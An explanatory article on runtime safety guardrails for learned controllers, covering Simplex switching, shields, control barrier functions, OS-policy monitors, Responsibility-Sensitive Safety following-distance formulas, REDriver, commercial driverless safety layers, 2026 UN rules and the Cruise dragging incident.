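An alert works when a person has time to act on it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a cockpit voice warned the pilot about his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor called three times over the radio, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues (2023) report in *Responsible (use of) AI* that the system had saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by November 2023.

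Blocking a decision is appropriate when doing nothing is safe. Withholding a discount harms nobody, but blocking a steering command leaves the car on its old course, which may be dangerous. Blocking also causes trouble if the program that made the request can't handle a refusal. It may retry thousands of times, or record an offer as sent when it wasn't.

Clipping moves a number to the edge of its permitted range. Suppose the rain rule limits a car to 20 m/s, the car is doing 19, and the guardrail currently permits accelerations from −4 to +0.5 m/s². The driving model asks for +1.5. The guardrail returns

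a′ = max(−4, min(0.5, 1.5)) = 0.5.

The car still speeds up, but more gently. A request for +0.3 would have gone through unchanged. Clipping suits quantities for which a smaller number means a milder version of the same action, but it suits refunds badly. If a drifting model outputs €2,000 when the shop owes the customer €20, clipping to a limit of €200 still overpays the customer by €180, so blocking the refund is better. Clipping can also hide drift. If the model outputs +1.5 all day, the car still seems to drive normally, so the guardrail should log every request it changes.

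When a limit ties several quantities together, clipping each one separately can still leave the combination over the limit. A car's tyres, for example, use the same grip for braking and turning. Suppose the limit on combined acceleration is 5 m/s² and the model outputs 4 for each. Both are below 5, but together they come to √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. The guardrail can instead choose the permitted action nearest to the model's output, which is about 3.5 for each, but that isn't always the best action. Braking at 4 and turning at 3 is also within the limit and would be better if the car needed to stop quickly, but a calculation that only minimises the change won't produce it.

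A stronger response transfers control from the model to a fallback, such as pulling over or sending offers on a fixed schedule. This makes sense when one bad request suggests that the next will be bad too. It fails when the fallback doesn't suit the situation, such as when a car stops for safety and causes harm on the road.

Human review suits decisions that are rare, expensive and can wait, such as refunds above €200. The system needs a safe way to wait for the answer, and enough reviewers to handle the volume. If drift raises the number of large refunds from 20 a day to 2,000, reviewers will fall behind or start approving requests without reading them.

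### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, a common design for switching to a fallback, combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple trusted controller, and logic that chooses between them. The design was about twenty years old in 2017, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*.

Knowing when to switch is the difficult part, because a system can be within its limit and already certain to break it. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s, 50 m from a wall, will hit the wall if it can brake at no more than 4 m/s², because it needs 25² / (2 × 4) ≈ 78 m to stop. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states, K, from which the fallback can always keep the system within its limit. For the car, K contains the states in which the stopping distance, v²/8, is no greater than the distance to the wall.

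In every control cycle, the basic filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe does the following:

1. It predicts the state one cycle later if the machine follows the main controller's request.
2. If that state is in K, it passes the request on.
3. If not, it uses the fallback's action.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 52 m left. It needs 50 m to stop, so it has 2 m to spare. The model outputs an acceleration of +0.5 m/s². After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, the car would have 50.0 m left and need 50.25 m to stop, so the filter brakes instead. Braking for a tenth of a second uses 1.98 m of road and shortens the stopping distance by the same amount, so the car still has 2 m to spare.

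Engineers can compute K in advance, which makes the check fast but is impractical for complicated machines. They can instead have the system simulate the fallback in every cycle and check whether it would end somewhere safe. Auto GCAS does this by predicting the path of its recovery manoeuvre and comparing it with a terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path is about to meet the terrain. Longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model of the machine.

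Switching too early is a false intervention. For Auto GCAS, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They used the results to set a standard under which a recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work.

A system near the edge of K may also switch rapidly between controllers, which wears out the machinery. One remedy is to keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Another is to mix the two controllers' commands in changing proportions, but this is harder to verify because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the system straight into the obstacle.

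If K covers only a small part of the truly safe region, Simplex has to switch early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this early switching by using several trusted controllers. The method computes safe regions for different conditions in advance, then assembles the one that applies as the robot moves. In tests, both in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, it kept the robot safe during deliberate faults and while a learned controller drove it.

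The switching logic took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control cycle. Safety depends on the worst case, because a check that finishes late cannot protect that cycle.

### Shields

Software can also work out the permitted actions from a model of the system. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) describes how to generate a "shield" from a short list of rules and attach it to a hardware design too complex to verify. The shield must satisfy the rules whatever the design does, and change the design's output only when necessary.

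Their example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A simple table of forbidden outputs can enforce the first two rules. The third depends on the previous lights, so the shield has to store which road had green.

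When the rules depend on past outputs, one fault can make the right response to the next output ambiguous. Suppose the farm road has green and the faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can correct this to red for both, or to green for the farm road only. If the controller next gives the highway green, the correct response depends on which of the two the controller should have produced. Bloem and colleagues have the shield track both possibilities and count a second fault only when the controller's output fits neither. After a first fault, the shield may differ from the controller for at most a fixed number of steps. If another fault occurs during that recovery, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

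The generator models the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. In each round, the surroundings choose an input, such as an approaching ambulance, and the system chooses an output. The system loses if it ever reaches a forbidden state. To find the states from which the system can always avoid losing, the generator starts with every state that isn't forbidden. It then repeatedly removes states from which the surroundings can force the system out of the set, until there are none left to remove. The shield permits only outputs that keep the system in the remaining set.

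*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct any unsafe action it chooses. This keeps the learner within the rules during training as well as in use. The game used to build the shield accounts for later moves, so a shielded car heading for a cliff slows down long before it reaches the edge.

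A shield responds within the same step, so it suits machines that can't halt or queue their actions. Its weakness is that its model of the surroundings has to include everything that might happen. If the model assumes that other cars never reverse, the shield gives no guarantee against one that does. Papers such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) continue the research on these limits. MDPs (Markov decision processes) are models that give the probability of each result of an action.

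### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a guardrail tighten its limit gradually as the system approaches the boundary. It is a function h of the state z that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the rain rule, h = 20 − v. The guardrail requires h to fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Under this condition, h is always at least h(0)e^(−γt), so a car that starts below the limit never passes it. Since h falls as fast as the car accelerates, dh/dt = −a, and the condition becomes

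a ≤ γ(20 − v).

With γ = 0.5 per second and v = 19 m/s, the largest permitted acceleration is 0.5 m/s², the upper limit used in the clipping example. The limit falls to 0.1 m/s² at 19.8 m/s and to zero at 20 m/s. A larger γ makes the guardrail intervene later and more abruptly. If γ is 0.5 per second, the guardrail starts reducing a request for +1.5 m/s² above 17 m/s, but if γ is 2 per second, it does so only above 19.25 m/s.

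For more complicated machines, the guardrail solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle. If the state changes at the rate p(z) + q(z)a, the problem is

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² over the actions a′ that the machine can perform, subject to ∇h(z) · (p(z) + q(z)a′) ≥ −α(h(z)).

The first part minimizes the change to the model's request, a. The second is the barrier condition, where α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. Because the condition is linear in a′, a computer can usually solve the problem quickly.

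Finding h is the hard part. The machine must be able to satisfy the condition from every state in the safe set, and Jäger and colleagues call constructing such functions for complicated machines with limited controls an open problem. The action must also directly affect h's rate of change. If h is the distance to a wall, its rate of change depends on the car's speed, not its current acceleration, so the condition can't restrict the brakes. Setting h to the distance left after braking, d − v²/8, solves this.

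Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions remove the rapid switching of Simplex, but Jäger and colleagues say that barrier functions can also cause it, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. The claims differ because only the second takes noisy measurements into account, while the first describes the mathematics, so engineers should check for switching on the real machine.

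### When no action is permitted

The optimisation problem has no solution if the limits contradict each other. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s when rainfall rises above 5 mm/h. The barrier condition now requires a ≤ 0.5 × (20 − 30) = −5 m/s². But the guardrail also limits braking to 4 m/s² to prevent a skid, which requires a ≥ −4 m/s², so no value of a satisfies both limits.

Engineers need to decide which limit takes priority before the conflict occurs. If avoiding a skid ranks higher, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and temporarily breaches the barrier condition. After half a second it has slowed to 28 m/s, where the condition requires braking at 4 m/s², so the car can satisfy both limits again. From then on, it approaches 20 m/s ever more slowly under the condition, and after ten seconds it would still be doing about 20.07 m/s. To meet a ten-second deadline, engineers would have to aim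 slightly below 20 m/s.

Conflicts are more likely when different teams build separate guardrails. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. A system with separate guardrails may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while doing so. A combined guardrail can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

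### Why the limit holds for any upstream model

A bad action can be replaced with a permitted one only if a permitted one exists, which Simplex guarantees. Let z_t be the state in cycle t, F(z, a) the state that follows when action a is taken in state z, and b(z) the fallback's action in state z. Let K be a set of states that are all within the limit, and suppose that the fallback keeps the system in K, meaning that if z is in K, so is F(z, b(z)).

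The claim is that a system that starts in K stays there. The proof is by induction. The first state, z_0, is in K by assumption. Now suppose that z_t is in K. There are two cases:

- If the filter passes the model's request a, it has already checked that F(z_t, a) is in K, so z_{t+1} is in K.
- If the filter uses the fallback, z_{t+1} = F(z_t, b(z_t)), which is in K because the fallback never leaves K.

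Either way, z_{t+1} is in K, and so is every later state. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose a.

It does depend on four conditions, each of which can fail in practice:

- Safe start: the system has to begin in K. The car doing 30 m/s when heavy rain arrives does not, because the change in weather has moved the boundary past it.
- Correct state: the guardrail has to know z, and a wrong speed reading can make an unsafe state look safe.
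- Bounded dynamics: F has to predict the next state, or at least the prediction error must have a known bound. In the second case, the filter accepts an action only if the next state is in K for every error within the bound.
- Working fallback: the fallback has to do what the proof assumes. If a wet road reduces braking from 4 to 3 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 67 m to stop, and a filter that allows for 50 m will act too late.

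The third condition can fail even in the shop, where the fallback is to send nothing. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 accounts have received a discount, which is exactly the 10% cap. If the shop then deletes 1,000 dormant accounts that had received none, the share rises to 10.1% without another discount being sent. The shop can avoid this by fixing the account total at the start of each period or by stopping a little below the cap.

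### Guardrails for learned operating-system policies

Operating systems offer a test of these ideas in ordinary software. They constantly decide which program runs next and what to keep in memory. Learned models can make some of these decisions better than hand-written rules on average, but occasionally they do much worse. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which developers state a property and a response, and software turns them into a monitor inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

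They list six kinds of property:

| Property | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Inputs resemble the training data |
| Robustness | Similar inputs lead to similar decisions |
| Legal outputs | The model doesn't, for example, allocate more memory than exists |
| Decision quality | Decisions beat a simple baseline, such as random choice |
| Overhead | Running the model costs less than it gains |
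| Fairness and liveness | No program waits too long for its turn |

The first two are closer to inference guardrails because they concern the model's inputs and its sensitivity to them. The others limit the system's actions or their results.

A check can run on a timer or whenever a chosen function is called. Checking on each call can catch a bad decision before it takes effect, while a timer adds less overhead but finds problems afterwards. When a check finds a violation, the monitor can report it, replace the model with a known safe policy, request retraining, or free resources by lowering the priority of other tasks or even ending them. Retraining is slow, and a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

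The one worked case is LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a request to a solid-state drive will be fast or slow. If the model predicts a slow response, the system sends the request to another drive with a copy of the data. A "false submit" is a request that the model predicts will be fast but that turns out to be slow. The guardrail checks once a second whether false submits exceed 5%. If they do, it switches the model off and returns to the default Linux policy. In the experiment, average response times after the switch were shorter than with LinnOS running without a guardrail, but Saxena and colleagues don't state by how much.

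This guardrail limits how long bad decisions continue but cannot prevent the first ones, since a modern drive can serve many thousands of requests in a second. That is reasonable when the harm is slow storage, but it would be unacceptable for brakes. The check also isn't fully independent, because slides by Saxena and colleagues show that code inside LinnOS calculates the false-submit rate. A bug in that code could keep the reported rate low while the real one rose.

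The published rule has no step for switching the model back on. While the model is off, it makes no predictions, so there are no new false submits to count. Developers would need to run it in the background, without acting on its output, to learn whether it has recovered.

Guardrails can also interfere with one another. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one breach may cause another, so the system swings between the two. For example, one guardrail might lower a task's priority to speed up memory access, and another might raise it again because the task has waited too long.

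Saxena and colleagues suggest running their monitors as eBPF programs, which Linux can load into its kernel without a restart. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses eBPF to enforce security rules, a related problem that doesn't involve learned models.

### Failing open and failing closed

A guardrail can crash, lose its data or take too long to respond. When that happens, a guardrail that fails open lets actions through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks all model-driven actions until the check works again. The choice depends on whether an unchecked action or a stopped system would do more harm.

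When its data is corrupted, the health app fails closed by making no recommendation, and the user loses very little. The shop can also fail closed, because pausing new discounts for an hour costs it less than an hour of discounts with no cap.

Auto GCAS fails open, meaning that it must not start a recovery if one of the systems that support it has failed. This is because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, and because there is normally a pilot who can still fly. Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

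A driverless car can't simply stop acting, because it would keep moving. It needs a fallback that works without the failed component, such as slowing down in its lane using a separate sensor. The guardrail also needs a deadline, so that the fallback starts if no answer has come by then.

Some systems fail open by accident. A programmer wraps the guardrail in an error handler so that a bug in it can't crash the shop's software, and the handler lets the offer through whenever the check raises an error. The code works until the counting service goes offline, and then the system stops enforcing the cap without warning.

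## Guardrails in automated driving

An automated car updates its plan many times a second, so a bad plan can injure someone before a person can step in. Engineers therefore have to work out the car's numerical limits in advance. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

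Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that an automated car never causes a crash. No rule can guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop the others from driving into it. RSS turns the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas for five rules of thumb: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

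### The following distance, term by term

The rule against hitting the car in front sets a minimum gap, which has to be long enough for a specific bad case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and happens to be speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, but only as hard as its engineers can be sure it will. The calculation needs six numbers:

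- the rear car's speed, v_r = 25 m/s
- the front car's speed, v_f = 20 m/s
- the rear car's response time, ρ = 0.5 s
- its greatest acceleration during that time, a = 2 m/s²
- the braking it can be sure of, b_r = 4 m/s²
- the hardest braking expected from the front car, b_f = 8 m/s²

The minimum gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, less the distance the front car covers while stopping:

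d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f).

During the response time, the rear car covers 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 m at its original speed. Speeding up adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m and brings it to 26 m/s. Braking from 26 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 26² / 8 = 84.5 m. The front car, meanwhile, moves 20² / 16 = 25 m before it stops, and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The minimum gap is therefore 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 25 = 72.25 m. (If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum is zero.)

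The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so a separate argument must show that they don't collide before then. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Most of the 72.25 m comes from the rear car's braking, so the result depends heavily on b_r. If rain cuts the assured braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the braking distance rises to 26² / 6 ≈ 112.7 m and the minimum gap to about 100.4 m. If the software still used 4 m/s², it would accept a gap of 72.25 m, and in the bad case the rear car would hit the stopped car at 13 m/s (47 km/h).

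Rain also weakens the front car's braking. Lowering b_f from 8 to 6 m/s² would bring the gap back down to about 92.1 m, but a cautious rule leaves b_f at 8 m/s² because the front car may be braking on a drier patch of road.

### What the car must do when the gap is too short

This rule doesn't restrict the driving software while the gap is long enough. When the gap falls below the minimum, the situation is classed as dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time ρ, it may still accelerate at up to a. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least b_r until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

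The required response is often mild. Suppose the front car in the example holds a steady 20 m/s and the rear car gets slightly closer than the 72.25 m minimum. The rear car continues at 25 m/s for half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s². After just over a tenth of a second of braking, it has slowed enough that the minimum distance is less than the actual gap, and it no longer has to brake. It needs to stop completely only if the front car actually brakes hard.

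Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, much as in the proof for Simplex, that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front. The proof assumes that the front car doesn't reverse and never brakes harder than b_f.

When many cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest. On a single road, these limits can't contradict each other, because each one only caps how fast the car may speed up. The definitions must be chosen carefully to avoid conflicts. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, that rule could conflict with the need to brake for the car ahead.

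RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The car then corrects whichever distance became unsafe last. It brakes if it has caught up with a car in its lane, and stops moving sideways if it has drifted towards a car beside it. The sideways limits can conflict where roads of different shapes meet, as at a roundabout, so RSS adds rules on right of way.

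### Friction, slope and excess caution

The most detailed criticism of RSS came from a project meant to check and improve it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast worked through the physics behind the braking numbers in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Intel, which then owned Mobileye, employed Weast and paid for the research.

They object that nobody knows b_r and b_f exactly. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, which changes with water, ice, gravel, tyre wear and temperature. Hot or wet brakes are weaker, and cornering uses part of the grip. On a downhill road, gravity also pulls against the brakes. A car that can brake at 4 m/s² on the flat can manage only about 3 m/s² on a 10% descent, so the slope alone lengthens the gap in the example as much as the rain did.

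The front car's braking limit is just as uncertain, and the danger is that it stops faster than assumed. Most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners can fit better brakes or stickier tyres, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. Koopman and colleagues also describe a snowy road where the front car brakes on cleared wheel tracks while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

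Assuming the worst-case value for every number would keep the proof valid but make the car useless. The table shows how the gap in the example grows as the rear car's assured braking falls, with everything else unchanged.

| Illustrative conditions | Assured braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 4 m/s² | 72.25 m |
| Wet, or a 10% descent | 3 m/s² | 100.4 m |
| Wet and a 10% descent | 2 m/s² | 156.75 m |
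| Ice | 1 m/s² | 325.75 m |

Koopman and colleagues calculated that a car on ice would need a gap of more than half a kilometre behind a car on a good surface, with both travelling at 25 m/s. They point out that other drivers won't put up with such a gap on a warm summer day.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. If the rear car has better brakes, the cars can collide partway through braking even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. At the same speeds as before, but with the rear car braking at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of 5 m. But the rear car starts out faster and gains 11.25 m on the front car before their speeds are equal, so they collide if the gap is shorter than that. The paper adds a second formula to cover this case, which matters most when a car estimates how well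 the particular vehicle ahead, such as an old lorry, can brake in order to justify following more closely. The case rarely arises under a rule that assumes every front car has strong brakes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly anticipated the complaint about caution. They accept that choosing the numbers means trading safety against usefulness. If the software assumed that the front car could brake without limit, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They propose that regulators choose reasonable values that differ for wet roads, ice and snow. This makes the rule usable but changes what the proof means, because a car that obeys an official value of b_f can still hit a car that brakes harder, and RSS would then not hold it responsible.

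Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice on a hill", and calculating a worst-case gap for each. The car switches gaps as conditions change, and can do so early, such as before reaching a bridge in near-freezing weather. If conditions fall outside every part, it uses a defensive behaviour such as stopping.

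The proof holds within each part, but the car may still pick the wrong part. Koopman and colleagues concede that this approach may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around". Its practical advantage is that engineers can test each part on a track and put most of their effort into the common ones. But Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of choosing between the parts to future work, and a car that mistakes an icy road for a wet one still follows far too closely.

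### What RSS does not cover

RSS covers driving decisions and assumes that the hardware and software carry them out without faults. It also needs correct distances and speeds, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately. If perception errors make those measurements wrong, a car can apply the distance rule correctly and still drive too close to another vehicle.

The five rules also cover only how to avoid collisions, not what a car should do after one. A car that stops in the middle of a junction and stays there, blocking ambulances, can still be a safe distance from the car in front. Much of traffic law, such as when to switch on fog lights, has nothing to do with the distance between cars.

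### Repairing a plan so that it obeys traffic law

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) tries to enforce traffic law more directly by adding a guardrail to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It uses Chinese traffic laws that largely the same team had already written in signal temporal logic for LawBreaker, an earlier testing tool. The guardrail sits between the part of Apollo that plans the car's path and the part that operates the steering and brakes, and it changes neither.

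The software calculates the margin by which each new plan obeys the law. If the margin falls below a chosen threshold, the software finds the earliest moment when it does and works out which quantity, such as speed or position, would raise the margin fastest if changed slightly. It then changes that quantity in the plan. A second check handles simple commands, such as switching on the fog lights.

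In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a car approaches a traffic light that is about to turn red. The plan puts it 8.15 m before the stop line after six seconds and 0.75 m past the line after eight. The margin at six seconds is 6.15, below the threshold of 10, so REDriver moves the six-second position back by 7.7 m, which raises the margin to 13.85.

The repair leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the plan's positions and speeds no longer match. The car would now have to average 8.3 m/s to reach the position originally planned for eight seconds, which is still past the line, but the plan has it slowing from about 5 to 4 m/s. Sun and colleagues accept such mismatches because avoiding them would amount to rebuilding Apollo's planner. The planner also keeps issuing new plans, so each repair only has to push the car in the right direction for a moment.

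REDriver was tested in a simulator at three junctions where Apollo was known to break traffic-light laws. The table gives the number of lawful runs out of 100.

| Junction | Apollo alone | With REDriver, best threshold | With REDriver, threshold of 1.0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 75 to 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 to 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 to 43 |

The improvement at the first two junctions is large and doesn't depend on a lucky threshold, since every value from 0.3 to 0.9 gave at least 88 lawful runs. At the T-junction, the rise from 45 to 55 could easily be due to chance, especially as 55 is the best result from 13 settings. Traffic there was heavy, and Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop, which overrides the planned path and therefore REDriver's repairs.

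The last column shows the effect of an overcautious guardrail. Many lawful plans have a margin of 1, so a threshold of 1.0 or more makes REDriver change plans that need no repair. The share of plans it changed rose from less than 10% to between 17% and 52%, and the car broke the law more often than with a lower threshold. The check was fast enough, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

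At the first two junctions, Apollo had mostly failed by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver helped by making the car drive on. This is unusual for a guardrail, and riskier than making the car brake. Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. But if Apollo has stopped because it has partly detected a cyclist, a rule that makes the car drive on at a green light overrides a useful stop.

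REDriver also enforced only seven of the 14 laws and sub-rules in the main test, by the lenient standard that more than half the runs were lawful. The simulator lacked the features to test the rest. For example, its car had no fog lights.

### Judging when a learned component can be trusted

REDriver and the distance rule both depend on a learned component's description of the road, which may be wrong. MoDALAS, a framework by Langford and colleagues, checks whether the car should rely on that component.

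Engineers first write a goal model, a tree with the system's purpose at the top and more specific requirements below it. A rover's purpose might be to reach its destination safely. To do that, it must detect obstacles, so its object detector must work in the current conditions. Software can evaluate most of these requirements from ordinary measurements, such as speed or distance, but it can't measure whether the detector is working because it has no correct answer to compare with the detector's output.

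MoDALAS fills that gap with a prediction from its second neural network. Before release, the engineers expose the detector to simulated dust, glare and similar conditions, record how much its performance drops, and train the second network on the results. While the rover is driving, this network uses the camera image to estimate whether the detector's performance is nearly normal, degraded or too poor to use. The software puts the estimate into the goal model and re-evaluates the tree. If a requirement fails, the rover switches to its more cautious mode.

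Langford and colleagues demonstrated this on a rover, which shows that the mechanism works but not how many accidents it would prevent on a public road. An unfamiliar kind of interference that misleads the first network can also mislead the second, because the second learned only from conditions the engineers thought to simulate.

Bensalem and colleagues' continuous-engineering method deals with unfamiliar situations by treating safety as a cycle. A team designs the system, tests it in simulation against formal requirements, and releases it with monitors that check the same requirements on the road. The designers then use the monitors' records to improve the learned components and the tests before the next release. The method's automotive applications include automated valet parking, in which a car finds a space and parks itself. The case studies show that the tools work together in realistic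 projects, but they don't compare accident rates with and without the method. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that checking the same requirements in simulation and on the road gives engineers a way to find where the simulation was wrong.

### Safety layers in commercial systems

By 2026, at least two large developers had described systems in which a separate layer can overrule a learned driver. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes an onboard layer that verifies each path the learned driver produces. The company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop".

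However, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning, so it is not a plain list of rules. The 2025 post also shows that the model that generates the car's paths produces signals for validating them. These signals probably make the check better informed but less independent.

Nvidia, which supplies driving software to carmakers, uses a design closer to Simplex. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a learned system that handles the whole task from sensors to driving, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel. A diagram in an Nvidia product brief shows safety guardrails between the two. In the diagram, the car's controls receive either a validated plan from the learned system or a fallback plan from the conventional one. The software is on the road in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which has driver assistance rather than full automation.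 Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing for robotaxis, with independent safety checks on a driving model called Alpamayo.

Developers disagree about whether the extra layer is worth having. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that competitors who rely on a single learned system are taking a risk. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a cheaper way to build driverless cars would erase much of its lead.

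The published safety results are for whole vehicles, so they don't show how well the guardrail layer works. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and the CLA was the best performer of 2025 in Euro NCAP's safety tests. Those results also depend on the vehicles' sensors and, for the CLA, its crash protection. To judge the layer itself, outsiders would need to know how often it rejects a plan and how often the rejected plan was really unsafe, but Waymo's two posts give neither figure.

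### Binding rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, monitor their cars after release and record safety data on board. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules don't cover assisted driving, as CTV News notes in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they wouldn't apply to a car like the CLA.

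The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a regulation for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. It can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

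The other version is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, the regulation doesn't change American law unless the US government adopts it, which the firm considers very unlikely.

Neither version works like a guardrail. The draft that Sidley analysed requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical limits. The manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. Session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* confirm that both versions rely more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests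 with pass marks.

For RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide how hard a car must assume the car in front can brake. Under the UN approach, each manufacturer chooses its own figure and justifies it to the authorities. The figure can then change as brakes and sensors improve, but different authorities can accept different following distances from different manufacturers for the same road.

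American rules are stricter in form, since federal vehicle standards bind every manufacturer and must by law be specific and objective, but they hardly cover the driving itself. According to Sidley, the United States had no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the UN's as of March 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would give the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, clearer powers and replace the current mixture of state rules. American authorities have acted mostly after something went wrong, by using recalls and withdrawing state permits.

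### Two fallbacks that went wrong

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, faced both of these measures after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then carried out its fallback, which was to pull over. She was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), at up to about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

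Pulling over is normally sensible after a minor bump, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The mistake was in how the software chose between pulling over and staying put. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore treated moving as safe, even though the person the car had hit was in front of it and then under it.

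California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

The fallback failed because the software had incorrect information about the car's situation. The right response depended on whether anybody was under the car, but the software relied on an inference about the type of collision. A more cautious rule would require the car to stay still after any possible contact with a person until somebody has confirmed that it is safe to move. This would have prevented the dragging, but it would also leave some lanes blocked after harmless bumps.

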